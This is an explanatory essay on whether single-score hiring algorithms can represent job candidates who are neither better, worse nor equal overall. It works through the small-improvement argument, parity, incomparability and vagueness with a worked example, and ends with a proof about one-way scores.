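# Can a ranking algorithm represent candidates who are neither better, worse nor equal overall?

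## What does a ranking algorithm assume about the candidates it ranks?

A ranking algorithm takes a set of items and returns them in order, from first to last. Search engines use ranking algorithms to order web pages, and employers use them to order job applicants. An applicant has many attributes, such as skills, experience, reliability and the ability to get on with colleagues, and the algorithm turns all of them into one position on a list. Many philosophers doubt that such a list can represent every pair of applicants. They hold that when two good candidates are very different, sometimes neither is better and yet they are not equally good.

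Hiring usually has four stages, which Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* lists as sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Employers can use ranking at each one. In sourcing, the employer gathers a pool of possible applicants, and Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* how search and recommendation systems rank people for an opening and openings for people. In screening, software scores CVs, questionnaires or performance in online games to narrow the pool, and in interviews it can score the answers. Fritts and Cabrera write in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem* that a tool might recommend the best remaining candidates at selection, though the personnel managers whose survey answers they discuss expected the early stages to change most.

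*Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a 2021 survey in which 94% of responding employers in the US, the UK and Germany used automated tools to filter or rank candidates. That figure combines filtering with ranking, which is a different task. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found employers starting with "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the legal right to work in the country. A ranking, unlike a filter of that kind, requires a view about which candidates are better than others.

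Employers rank applicants because they receive so many applications. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that received around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2,404 applications per position in the records of one vendor, pymetrics. With this many applications, the ranking determines which ones a person looks at. An employer may reject an applicant whose score falls below a set threshold before a recruiter has seen the application, according to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026).

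### How an application becomes a place on a list

In a press release, HiringThing (2026), which sells software for tracking applicants, advertises a feature that scores every applicant against the job description and lets the employer adjust the criteria and their weights. Workable (2026), another vendor, says in its own press release that its software scores each applicant on fourteen dimensions and produces a ranked shortlist. The simplest procedure that would do this is to measure each attribute, rescale the measurements, weight them, add them up, and sort by the total.

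Measuring candidates is hard. In early 2026 the campaign group Privacy International applied with identical CVs to ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. *Humanless Resources?*, the group's report, found that match scores varied between submissions on both platforms, and on Talenteria by enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. Better software could in principle fix this serious fault, but the puzzle about ranking would remain even if every measurement were perfect, so the example that follows assumes perfect measurements.

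Ana, Ben and Cleo apply for the same job, and the employer cares about two things, productivity and team spirit. Suppose that productivity is the number of orders an applicant handles in a trial week, on a range from 0 to 200, and that team spirit is an average rating from former colleagues, on a range from 1 to 5. Ana handles 180 orders and has a rating of 2.6. Adding those two numbers as they stand would give 182.6, and team spirit would hardly count. So the system first puts both on a scale from 0 to 10:

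rescaled value = 10 × (raw value − bottom of range) / (top of range − bottom of range)

Ana's 180 orders become 9, and her rating of 2.6 becomes 4. Ben, with 100 orders and a rating of 4.2, gets 5 and 8. Cleo, with 80 orders and a rating of 3, gets 4 and 5. (The choice of range matters. If the employer had taken 300 orders as the top, Ana's productivity would come out as 6.)

A *weighted sum* multiplies each attribute by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the weight on productivity is *w*, a number between 0 and 1, the weight on team spirit is 1 − *w*. Ana's weighted sum is then 9*w* + 4(1 − *w*), or 4 + 5*w*.

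| | Productivity | Team spirit | Weighted sum | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 4 + 5*w* | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Ben | 5 | 8 | 8 − 3*w* | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 5 − *w* | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

The weight *w* sets the exchange rate between productivity and team spirit. At *w* = 0.5, one point of productivity makes up for one point of team spirit, and at *w* = 0.6 it makes up for one and a half. Once *w* is set, sorting the candidates is trivial. Ben comes first if *w* is below 0.5 and Ana if it is above, so whoever sets the weight has a lot of power over the result.

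Many tools have no hand-set weights. Applicants to a pymetrics position played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. A trained model then scored their play from 0 to 1, and a cutoff at 0.5 separated "recommend" from "do not recommend". Bommasani and colleagues found that, on average, 41.8% of applications received "do not recommend". A model like this can combine attributes in much more complicated ways than a weighted sum, but like a weighted sum, it still produces one number for each applicant.

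This form is also common outside hiring. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a self-driving car whose planning software adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then picks the path with the best total. It also describes a simulated policy for donated livers that ranks patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor hospital.

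### Orders, ties and dominance

At *w* = 0.6 the list runs Ana, Ben, Cleo. This is a *total order*, which means that of any two candidates, one ranks above the other. At *w* = 0.5 Ana and Ben tie for first on 6.5, and Cleo follows on 4.5. The tie means this list is not a total order, but it is still a *complete ranking*, which compares every pair and allows ties. Any single numerical score produces a complete ranking, because of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

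Two candidates *tie*, in a stricter sense than the everyday one, when they are exactly equal overall, so any improvement in one makes that one better. The scores behave this way. If we raise Ana's productivity from 9 to 9.2 and call the result Ana-plus, her total at *w* = 0.5 rises from 6.5 to 6.6, which puts her ahead of Ben. It is much less obvious that an extra 0.2 points of productivity would decide the matter for a real employer who could not choose between Ana and Ben.

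Some comparisons can be made without weights. One candidate *dominates* another by being at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Ben dominates Cleo because he scores higher on both productivity (5 to 4) and team spirit (8 to 5), so he ranks above her at every value of *w*. Ana-plus also dominates Ana, although they differ only on productivity.

An employer who didn't trust any set of weights could rank candidates by dominance only. Ben would then rank above Cleo, and Ana would be unranked relative to both. A ranking that can leave some pairs unordered is called a *partial order*.

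Ana is almost certainly better than Cleo overall, even though neither dominates the other. Cleo is one point ahead on team spirit, which is enough to prevent dominance, but Ana is five points ahead on productivity, and her weighted sum is higher whenever productivity carries more than a sixth of the weight. Most employers would pick Ana without much thought. Ranking by dominance doesn't capture this because it ignores how large the differences are. Wang makes the same complaint about algorithms that only remove dominated options, because the remaining options can still include one that is plainly better than another.

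An *unranked pair*, by contrast, is a pair of candidates who are not equal overall, though neither is better. The term describes the relation between the two people, regardless of how any list presents them, and leaves open what explains it. They might be impossible to compare, or comparable in some fourth way, or "better" might be too vague to settle the case. Ana and Ben are a likely example, since each is four points ahead on one attribute and four behind on the other.

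### The completeness assumption

Sorting applicants by score involves an assumption about them only when an employer reads the list as a verdict on who is better. That verdict is right only if the applicants compare with one another as their scores do, so of any two applicants, one must be better or they must be equal. Decision theorists call this principle *completeness* and usually adopt it as an axiom. The applicants must also satisfy *transitivity*, which means that if Ana is better than Ben and Ben is better than Cleo, then Ana is better than Cleo.

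The Trichotomy Thesis is closely related to completeness. *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, by Sahlgren and Laitinen, states it as the claim that if two items are comparable, the first is better than, worse than or equal to the second. The thesis is weaker than completeness because it allows for pairs that are not comparable at all, which completeness rules out.

Sahlgren and Laitinen give an example in which the assumption seems strained. A technology company wants to hire an ethicist and has three strong applicants. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers with well-cited publications, and Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethical development in industry. A ranking system puts Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper, and nobody finds this strange. But when the recruiters compare Alex and Connie, whose degrees and careers have little in common,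 they wonder whether the system could settle the comparison even in principle. The system would still give Connie a score higher than, lower than or equal to Alex's, and the list would look as definite there as anywhere else.

An employer can treat the ranked list as only a suggestion about whose application to open first. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, compares much current use of such technology to working out a tip with a calculator, where the machine supplies information and people decide what to do with it. HiringThing advertises its ranked shortlist as a starting point. But it is difficult to keep treating the list this way when one recruiter has 2,404 applications. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate part of their hiring are likely relying on decisions in which no person has a meaningful role. (The evidence came from just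 over 30 employers who agreed to talk, so it can't establish exact proportions.) If nobody opens the applications at the bottom, the ranking has in effect rejected those candidates, whatever its makers intended.

### Different attributes, and different claims

People can rank options that combine different kinds of thing, so the common objection that scores like these make no sense because they add productivity to team spirit does not count against completeness. In Wang's example, a shopper may prefer a bundle of three apples and four oranges to one of five apples and two oranges. She may also be indifferent between the first bundle and one of one apple and seven oranges. She ranks the bundles even though apples and oranges are different kinds of thing. Employers do the same when they accept a slightly slower worker who is much easier to work with.

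Completeness requires every pair of candidates to have an overall order, and an employer who can make some trade-offs can't necessarily make them all. An employer may be certain that five points of productivity outweigh one point of team spirit, and so rank Ana above Cleo. But if Ana and Ben each lead by four points on a different one of these qualities, it doesn't follow that one of them must be better overall or that they must be exactly equal.

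The literature uses "incommensurable" in different senses, which are easy to confuse. Wang calls two options incommensurable when, taken as a whole, neither is better and they are not equal. Sahlgren and Laitinen reserve the word for things that lack a common unit of measurement, one of which may still be better than the other.

Scores also differ in what they are meant to measure. In an example from Fritts and Cabrera, an employer might give a vendor data on its past employees and ask for a prediction of each applicant's sales. Fabris and colleagues name tenure, or how long an employee stays, as another important target. Suppose the model predicts that Ana will sell goods worth $410,000 next year and Ben $380,000. Sums of money all lie on one scale, so completeness holds for sales whether or not it holds for candidates overall. The prediction may be inaccurate, or biased against some group,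 and next year's accounts will help show whether it was. Accounts cannot show in the same way that Ana was the better candidate overall, because that depends partly on how much sales should count against everything else.

The pymetrics score was an even narrower prediction. For each role, the company trained its model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. A high score therefore meant that an applicant played like the people already doing the job. The employer had to make the further inference that this applicant was better.

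Work on ranking often assumes, without much comment, that candidates can be ordered by worthiness. Search and recommendation systems commonly sort by a "relevance" score. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (Balagopalan, 2023) points out that researchers use relevance as a stand-in for worthiness without saying enough about what worthiness is, or for whom it is valuable. One condition the paper sets for a good stand-in is that ordering people by relevance should match ordering them by worthiness. This is a sensible test of a proxy, but it presupposes that an order of worthiness exists.

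An employer could reply that only sales matter in this job, so the best candidate is the one who will sell the most. That may be true of some jobs, and in those jobs predicting who will sell the most is the same as judging who is best. But an employer who also scores team spirit can't easily say this, unless they score it only because it helps to predict sales.

Suppose the employer wants the best candidate overall, all the measurements are correct, and Ana is neither better than, worse than nor equal to Ben overall. Can a ranking based on a single score represent that relation? If not, does it matter?

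## Can two candidates be neither better, worse nor equal?

Ana scores 9 for productivity and 4 for team spirit, Ben scores 5 and 8, and many employers would accept that neither is better overall. The obvious conclusion is that they are equal. The best-known reason to reject it is the *small-improvement argument*, which brings in Ana-plus, who handles 184 orders in the trial week where Ana handles 180 and so scores 9.2 for productivity. The argument has three premises:

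1. Ana is neither better nor worse than Ben.
2. Ana-plus is better than Ana.
3. Ana-plus is not better than Ben.

Suppose that Ana and Ben were equal. Ana-plus is better than Ana, and Ana would be as good as Ben, so Ana-plus would be better than Ben. That contradicts premise 3. So Ana and Ben are not equal, and since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

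The middle of this reasoning uses a mixed form of transitivity: if A is better than B, and B is equal to C, then A is better than C. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, derives this from the more general principle that equally good things can replace each other in any comparison. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, offer a second proof, which they think avoids transitivity. They assume that Ana and Ben are equal and put Ana in Ben's place in premise 3, which gives "Ana-plus is not better than Ana" and contradicts premise 2. But since Ana and Ben are different people, the swap is legitimate only if being equal in value guarantees that they compare in the same way with everyone else, which is Chang's principle.

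Someone could keep all three premises and still call Ana and Ben equal by giving up the principle. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, discusses a proposal of this kind by Nien-he Hsieh, who counts two things as equally good when they belong to the same "clump" of value. A clump can contain Ana, Ben and Ana-plus, even though Ana-plus is better than Ana. Chang objects that this is no longer equality in the usual sense, and she seems right. Two identical scores do not represent the relation between members of a clump.

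Premise 2 is hard to deny, because Ana-plus dominates Ana. More of a good thing can sometimes make the whole worse, but four extra orders a week would not. So the dispute is about the other two premises. People who think that one candidate is better, but that we can't tell which, reject premise 1, or premise 3 if the two tie exactly. The philosopher John Broome thinks that "better" is too vague for either premise to be plainly true. Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and Wlodek Rabinowicz can all accept the three premises, but they disagree about what relation then holds between the two candidates.

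### One small step along a line

An opponent might insist that four extra orders put Ana-plus slightly ahead of Ben. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gives a more abstract version of the argument that doesn't depend on a verdict about any particular pair. This version uses a sequence of candidates, each slightly better than the one before.

Ben dominates a version of Ana who scores 4 on both attributes. Suppose her productivity rises in steps of 0.2 until it reaches 9, which gives Ana herself, and her team spirit then rises in the same way until it reaches 8. This final version dominates Ben. Chang's intuition is that when two candidates are very different, one such small step cannot turn the worse candidate into the better one. If this is right, some version of Ana along the way is neither better nor worse than Ben. She cannot be equal to him either. If she were, adding half a step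 would make her better than Ben, and removing half a step would make her worse. Those two versions are one full step apart, so one small step would turn the worse candidate into the better one, which contradicts Chang's intuition.

Someone who believes in a single correct score will reject the intuition. They will hold that at some point on the line, 0.2 decides which candidate is better, just as one vote can decide an election. The abstract argument doesn't refute this view, but it shows that the view implies an exact tipping point for every pair of candidates, however different.

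The argument is older than the debate about parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) finds a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Savage and Luce wrote about preferences, and Raz and others later applied the argument to value.

### How people judge these cases

For decades philosophers relied on their own intuitions about such examples. Messerli and Reuter tested them on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In one study, 99 participants compared a successful career as a lawyer with one as an artist, while 97 compared careers at two similar law firms. Both groups could answer that one option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then compared the same two options after one had gained two extra holidays,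 and finally compared the improved option with its original version. A study of leisure followed the same steps, but the improvement was a dollar.

Of those who had answered "neither" about the law firms, only 9.8% kept that answer once one firm offered extra holidays, and 84.7% switched to the improved offer. When the options were lawyer and artist, 78.6% kept "neither". The small-improvement argument predicts this contrast. It also predicts that people who keep answering "neither" will judge the improved option better than its original, but the evidence for this is mixed. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, ran further studies in which participants named their own pairs of options they could not rank.

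| Choice | Improvement | Still "neither" after it | Of those, improved option better than its original | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer or artist | Two holidays | 79% | 20 of 33 (61%) | Messerli and Reuter |
| Friends or sport | One dollar | 60% | 71% | Messerli and Reuter |
| Two drinks | 5% discount | 38% | 6 of 21 (29%) | Reuter and Messerli |
| Two events | 5% discount | 37% | 3 of 14 (21%) | Reuter and Messerli |
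| Two courses of study | 5% discount | 51% | 17 of 29 (59%) | Reuter and Messerli |
| Two countries, for 1 year | A dollar a week | 47% | 13 of 39 (33%) | Reuter and Messerli |
| Two countries, for 25 years | A dollar a week | 54% | 22 of 42 (52%) | Reuter and Messerli |

Surprisingly, participants resisted the premise philosophers find safest, that the improved option is better than the original. Reuter and Messerli conclude that the importance of the choice matters, though the difference between one year and 25 years abroad was only marginally significant (p = 0.084). The order of the questions seems to matter more. When they asked 103 other people only whether the discounted option was better than the same option without the discount, between 85% and 91% said yes. Many of the earlier participants may therefore simply have repeated "neither", or found 5% off a drink too trivial to count.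 Some of the groups were also very small.

Messerli and Reuter describe anyone who affirms all three premises as violating transitivity, but affirming all three is not a confusion. An employer who ranks by dominance alone puts Ana-plus above Ana and leaves both unranked against Ben, and "better than" is still transitive. The relation "neither better nor worse" is not transitive in this ranking, but only people who already accept completeness are committed to its being transitive.

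The participants reported their own preferences, and none of them compared job applicants. The studies show that many people make the judgements in the argument, but not whether those judgements are correct. Other tests rely less on the word "neither". According to *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018), Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006 that two options count as incomparable for a person who will pay a small amount to postpone the decision. An employer who pays for another round of interviews before choosing between Ana and Ben would pass this test, even if the employer thinks that one of them is better and hopes to find out which.

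### Ignorance

*Epistemicists* hold that Ana is better, Ben is better, or they are exactly equal, but we do not know which. Their best argument is that people are bad at comparing very different things, and the small-improvement argument is most convincing for exactly those comparisons. If a recruiter can't tell whether Ana is slightly ahead of Ben or slightly behind, four extra orders a week won't help her tell, so her ignorance would also make her hesitate over Ana-plus.

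Chang answers with a case that seems to leave no room for ignorance. You taste a cup of sharp, full-bodied coffee and a cup of soothing, fragrant jasmine tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the first cup of tea, but still not better than the coffee. You have *first-person authority* over which drink tastes better to you, meaning that your sincere judgement settles the matter, except for differences too small to perceive. To call this ignorance, an epistemicist would have to claim that one drink tastes better to you and you cannot know it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan pointed out to Chang that your memory of the coffee may have faded by the time you drink the tea, so she changed the example to two dresses hanging side by side.

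Employers have no such authority over who is the better candidate, so an epistemicist can concede the drinks case and still hold that one job applicant is better or the two are equal, even if nobody can tell which. For cases like this, Chang describes a philosophy department that must decide which of two people, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writing so far. The committee reads everything, takes outside opinions, argues at length and concludes that neither has shown more. Chang stresses that its members have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a failure to find evidence that one is ahead. If they are wrong, so are many other careful people in similar cases, and the epistemicist should explain why.

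That is a fair demand, but the Aye and Bea case is weaker than the coffee and tea case, because a careful committee might well miss a small difference in talent. The coffee and tea case shows that two things can be neither better, worse nor equal in some respect, but it doesn't show how often this happens in hiring.

If ignorance is the right explanation, more evidence could in principle settle the matter, and a single score is the right form of answer. The measurements in this example are already perfect, so another trial week wouldn't tell us more about how productive Ana is. The remaining ignorance would be about *w*, the weight on productivity, and a machine would have to estimate its correct value. It's hard to say what data would be evidence of the correct weight rather than of what past employers wanted.

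### Incomparability

Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. Raz considered such options incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used the word whenever it is neither true that one option is better nor true that they are equal, so on his definition the small-improvement argument establishes incomparability directly. Chang uses the word more narrowly, for pairs between which no positive relation of value holds. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things compare, while "not worse than" only rules something out. The narrower sense is more useful here because it leaves open whether two candidates might compare in some way other than better, worse or equal.

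Incomparability has the advantage of simplicity, since it lets us take people's judgements about Ana, Ana-plus and Ben at face value without adding a new relation to explain them.

Chang argues against incomparability on the grounds that people make hard choices rationally, which would be mysterious if there were no comparison for the choice to rest on. Raz answers that if a pear and a banana are incomparable as desserts, wanting the pear can make it rational to choose the pear. Chang replies that if what you want is relevant to which dessert you should choose, it should have counted already, and then the pear was simply better. If it isn't relevant, bringing it in changes the question. This is a good objection to Raz's example, but Raz could say more simply that an employer who hires Ana has an excellent reason to hire her, which is her productivity, and no stronger reason not to. Chang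 doubts that this is enough, though many employers would be satisfied with it.

Messerli and Reuter also tested incomparability by experiment. Of 155 participants, 71 judged a career as a lawyer neither better nor worse than one as an architect. These people then said how many extra holidays would persuade them to choose one of the two careers, on average about nine, and rated how important holidays were to them. The researchers reasoned that if the careers were strictly incomparable, people would switch only for the holidays, so those who valued holidays more should need fewer. They found practically no correlation between the two answers (r = −0.07) and took this as evidence that people were comparing the careers. This inference is shaky because it assumes that no improvement could make one of two incomparable options better, which someone who believes in incomparability need not accept.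 Under dominance, for instance, Ana and Ben are unranked, but raising Ana's team spirit to 8 puts her above him.

If Ana and Ben are incomparable, the question of who is better has no answer. Even with complete data and a flawless definition of the job, a machine would have to leave the question unanswered to be accurate.

### Parity

Chang herself thinks Ana and Ben may be *on a par*, which means that they are comparable although neither is better and they are not equal. In *Hard Choices* she explains this by the direction and size of differences in value. If Ana is better than Cleo, the difference between them favours Ana and is not zero. If two candidates are equal or on a par, the difference favours neither, but it is zero when they are equal and not zero when they are on a par. She suggests that a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie are also on a par in taste: neither tastes better,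 yet the difference between them isn't zero, as it would be between the sorbet and itself.

A sceptic will ask whether this is a difference in overall value or only records that the desserts are unlike each other. Ana and Ben are four points apart on each attribute, in opposite directions, so they differ. The *chaining argument* is meant to show that they are also comparable in overall value.

Take the first half of the line again, from the version of Ana with 4 and 4 up to Ana herself. Ben is better than the version at the bottom, so the two are comparable. Chang's principle is that a small change in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair of very different things into an incomparable one. So Ben is also comparable with the version at 4.2 and 4, and with the next, and after 25 steps with Ana. By the small-improvement argument Ana is neither better than, worse than nor equal to Ben.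 There must then be a fourth way for two candidates to compare. (In Chang's own example Mozart takes Ben's place, and the line consists of ever worse sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one called Talentlessi.)

She limits the principle in two ways. It doesn't apply if the small steps add up to a new kind of value, as when repeated pay rises take someone from a median salary into the upper class. It also doesn't apply where a rule such as dominance decides what is comparable. Judged by dominance alone, Ben is better than the version of Ana with 5 and 4 but unranked against the version with 5.2 and 4, so one small step ends comparability. The chaining argument therefore works only if the employer can trade off productivity against team spirit, at least roughly. Most employers can, as the easy choice of Ana over Cleo shows.

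The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that it relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the paradox relies on the vagueness of "heap". Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that "comparable" isn't vague, because things cannot be more or less comparable, only comparable or not. Elson thinks this defence fails.

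Another reason for caution is that the same reasoning fails if we replace "comparable" with "better". If a small step could never stop Ben from being better, a chain of such steps along the whole line would leave him better than the version with 9 and 8, who dominates him. Some small step must therefore stop Ben from being better, and we need a reason why a small step couldn't also end comparability. Chang's reason is that a tiny change could hardly take two candidates from having a difference in value to having none, not even a zero difference. People who find that obvious will accept the chaining argument, but it is not clear what could persuade the rest.

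If Ana and Ben are on a par, extra trial weeks would not help a machine rank them, because the facts about them are already known. A more exact definition of "better candidate" would produce an order, but it would answer a different question from the one the employer asked. An accurate report would need a fourth verdict, parity, in addition to better, worse and equal.

Derek Parfit held a milder view that could also explain the case. In his example, judges compare two poets and a novelist for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, and neither is better than the Novelist. Parfit called the First Poet and the Novelist roughly equal because he thought such comparisons are inherently imprecise.

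### Vagueness

Broome thinks "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. A man with a little hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. On Broome's view, Ana and Ben are a similar borderline case, so it is neither true nor false that Ana is better than Ben, or that Ben is better than Ana.

Broome's argument uses a line much like the one from 4 and 4 up to 9 and 8, with Ben fixed as the standard of comparison. Raz and Chang believe that for some versions of Ana in the middle, it is simply false that either candidate is better. But "better" is a vague word, so this middle zone should have blurred edges. Near the top edge, there would be versions of Ana for which it is false that Ben is better, but neither true nor false that Ana is better. Broome then adds his *collapsing principle*: if it is false that Ben is better than Ana, and not false that Ana is better than Ben, then it is true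 that Ana is better than Ben. On this principle, every version of Ana in the blurred region is definitely better than Ben, so the zone has a sharp edge, which is hard to believe. Broome concludes that the whole middle zone is vague.

This argument depends mainly on the collapsing principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the principle faces so many counterexamples that other defenders of vagueness have moved to a simpler argument. They argue that everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we need neither incomparability nor a fourth relation. In *The small improvement argument*, Espinoza (2008) adds that the argument of that name can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since both would leave us unwilling to call Ana-plus better than Ben.

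One of Chang's two replies is that the cases feel different. We are as willing to call a borderline bald man bald as not bald, but the committee that studied Aye and Bea leans towards "neither is better" without also leaning towards "Aye is better".

Her other reply concerns how such cases can be resolved. Suppose Jack and Jill must sort a borderline man into a pile marked "bald" or "not bald", and the result has no consequences. If they choose different piles, they don't really disagree, because either pile is acceptable for a borderline case. But if they disagree about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, each can offer reasons, and stipulating what "creative" means would be an inappropriate way to end the argument.

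For Ana and Ben, this is a question about weights, because the choice of *w* decides who comes first. Someone who defends the vagueness explanation can treat each acceptable weight as one permissible way of making "better candidate" precise. Chang replies that people disagree in substance about how much each quality should count. That seems true of productivity and team spirit, since two managers who argue about them aren't arguing about what a word means. But Chang allows that some questions about what is relevant are merely verbal, and whether punctuality belongs under team spirit may be one of them.

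If vagueness is the explanation, a sharper definition would settle the case, and an employer who sets *w* at 0.55 does nothing worse than a legislature that sets the voting age at 18. The algorithm's ranking would then be correct by the employer's definition, and would mislead only people who thought the employer had discovered that definition rather than chosen it.

### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz starts from the preferences that people ought to have or are permitted to have. Ana is better than Ben if everyone ought to prefer her, and the two are equal if everyone ought to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

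This fits the small-improvement argument. Suppose that any weight on productivity from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable. At 0.4, Ben scores 6.8 and Ana-plus scores 6.08. At 0.6, Ana-plus scores 7.12 and Ben scores 6.2, so either preference is still permissible after the improvement. But Ana-plus scores higher than Ana at every weight, so everyone ought to prefer her to Ana. All three premises therefore hold without any special assumption about small differences.

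Each weight must apply to both candidates at once. On Joshua Gert's related account, each item has a range of values, and one item is better than another only if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Across the same weights, Ana's total runs from 6.0 to 7.0 and Ana-plus's from 6.08 to 7.12. These ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule Ana-plus would not be better than Ana, and premise 2 would be false.

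Chang makes two further objections to Gert, who defines the better option as the one it would be a mistake not to choose. First, Gert's definition makes it contradictory to say that someone may settle for a good enough option when a better one is available, but whether they may should be an open question. Second, Gert can't distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases it is no mistake to choose either option. Rabinowicz can avoid the second problem by calling two candidates incomparable when people ought neither to prefer one of them nor to be indifferent.

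A deeper worry is that Rabinowicz may have the explanation backwards. He explains the relation between the candidates by which preferences are permissible. But it seems natural to say that preferring Ana and preferring Ben are both permissible because neither is better. If that is the reason, the relation explains the permissions. Chang is sympathetic to his approach as a model of parity, but she doesn't want to assume that value comes down to which attitudes are fitting.

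On Rabinowicz's account, a reasonable employer could prefer either Ana or Ben. A machine that ranked one above the other would match a preference that such an employer could hold, but its ranking would be wrong as a claim about what every employer ought to prefer. No amount of data about Ana and Ben could determine whose preference the machine should adopt.

### What depends on the explanation

Equality is transitive. If Ana is equal to Ben and Ben is equal to Ana-plus, then Ana is equal to Ana-plus, so a list can put everyone who ties in the same place. Parity and incomparability aren't transitive. Ben can be on a par with both Ana and Ana-plus, or incomparable with both, even though Ana-plus is better than Ana. An employer therefore can't put the members of unranked pairs in one group and treat the group as a tie.

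Recording Ana and Ben as tied would be a mistake on any of these views. Raz, Chang and Rabinowicz all hold that they are not equal. If "better" is vague, it is not true that they are equal, and if we simply don't know how they compare, an exact tie is only one of many possibilities. Whether a single score can represent an unranked pair also depends little on which view is right, because the proof needs only the premises about Ana, Ana-plus and Ben.

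Other practical questions also depend on which explanation is correct. Collecting more data to find out who is better makes sense only if one of them is better. Fixing a weight by decree is harmless if "better" is vague, but if Ana and Ben are on a par, it replaces the employer's question with an easier one. Whether the case is one of vagueness or parity also affects whether the employer may settle the choice with a coin flip, and whether a person who commits to Ana adds something a machine could not. The arguments for parity are strongest for matters of taste and weaker for job applicants, so an employer who relies on them in hiring is taking a side in an open dispute.

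## Can a single score represent an unranked pair?

Suppose an algorithm gives each candidate a number, written s(Ana), s(Ben) and so on, and an employer reads the numbers as a complete account of who is better. One candidate is then better than another exactly when the first has the higher number. This reading leads to a contradiction in four steps:

1. Neither Ana nor Ben is better, so neither has the higher number: s(Ana) = s(Ben).
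2. Neither Ben nor Ana-plus is better: s(Ben) = s(Ana-plus).
3. It follows that s(Ana) = s(Ana-plus).
4. But Ana-plus is better than Ana, so s(Ana-plus) must be higher than s(Ana).

A single score therefore cannot represent these three candidates. The premises are those of the small-improvement argument. (Step 2 also needs Ben not to be better than Ana-plus, but that follows, since otherwise he would be better than Ana too.)

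The proof applies however the algorithm computes its scores, whether by a weighted sum or by a neural network with a billion parameters. Adding decimal places to the scores doesn't help. The proof also applies to letter grades, because for any two grades, either one is higher or they are the same.

A single score can represent a pool of only Ana, Ben and Cleo without contradiction. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 put the better candidate higher in every pair that has one. But they also make Ana and Ben look exactly equal, and nobody could tell from the scores that this is false. In general, a single score can reproduce every "better" in a finite pool if the relation "neither is better" is transitive there. The employer groups candidates together when neither is better than the other, then numbers the groups from the worst up. This method fails when Ana-plus joins the pool, because she and Ana would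 both have to share a group with Ben, even though she is better than Ana.

### What a one-way score preserves

The proof assumes that the employer reads the score in both directions: a better candidate has a higher number, and a higher number means a better candidate. Without the second half, the contradiction disappears. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann rebuilt the standard theory of utility on this basis. A better option always has the higher utility, but an option with higher utility need not be better. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote Aumann's view that completeness is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", that is, even as an ideal. (Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems in a note under the same title. It does hold when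 a finite number of linear functions defines the preferences, and two weighted sums will be enough for Ana and Ben.)

The weighted sum at *w* = 0.5 is a one-way score. It gives Ana-plus 6.6, Ana and Ben 6.5 each, and Cleo 4.5, so the better candidate in every ranked pair has the higher total. But Ana-plus leads both Ana and Ben by 0.1 even though she is better only than Ana, and a reader who sees only the totals can't tell which lead reflects a real advantage. Ana and Ben's equal totals also don't mean that they are equal overall.

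Hack, Braun and Gottwald (2021) prove in *Representing preorders with injective monotones* that a one-way score never ranks a candidate first if someone else in the pool is better, because the better person would have a higher score. So an employer with one vacancy can still hire the top scorer without passing over anyone better.

The guarantee doesn't extend to a shortlist. In a pool of Ana-plus, Ana, Ben and Cleo, nobody is better than Ana-plus or Ben, and Ana-plus is better than Ana. But at *w* = 0.6, a shortlist of two would include Ana-plus (7.12) and Ana (7.0) and leave out Ben (6.2). Hack and colleagues point out that maximising one such score may find only some of the unbeaten options. Under fairly mild conditions, every unbeaten option comes top on some such score, so the choice of score determines which of them wins.

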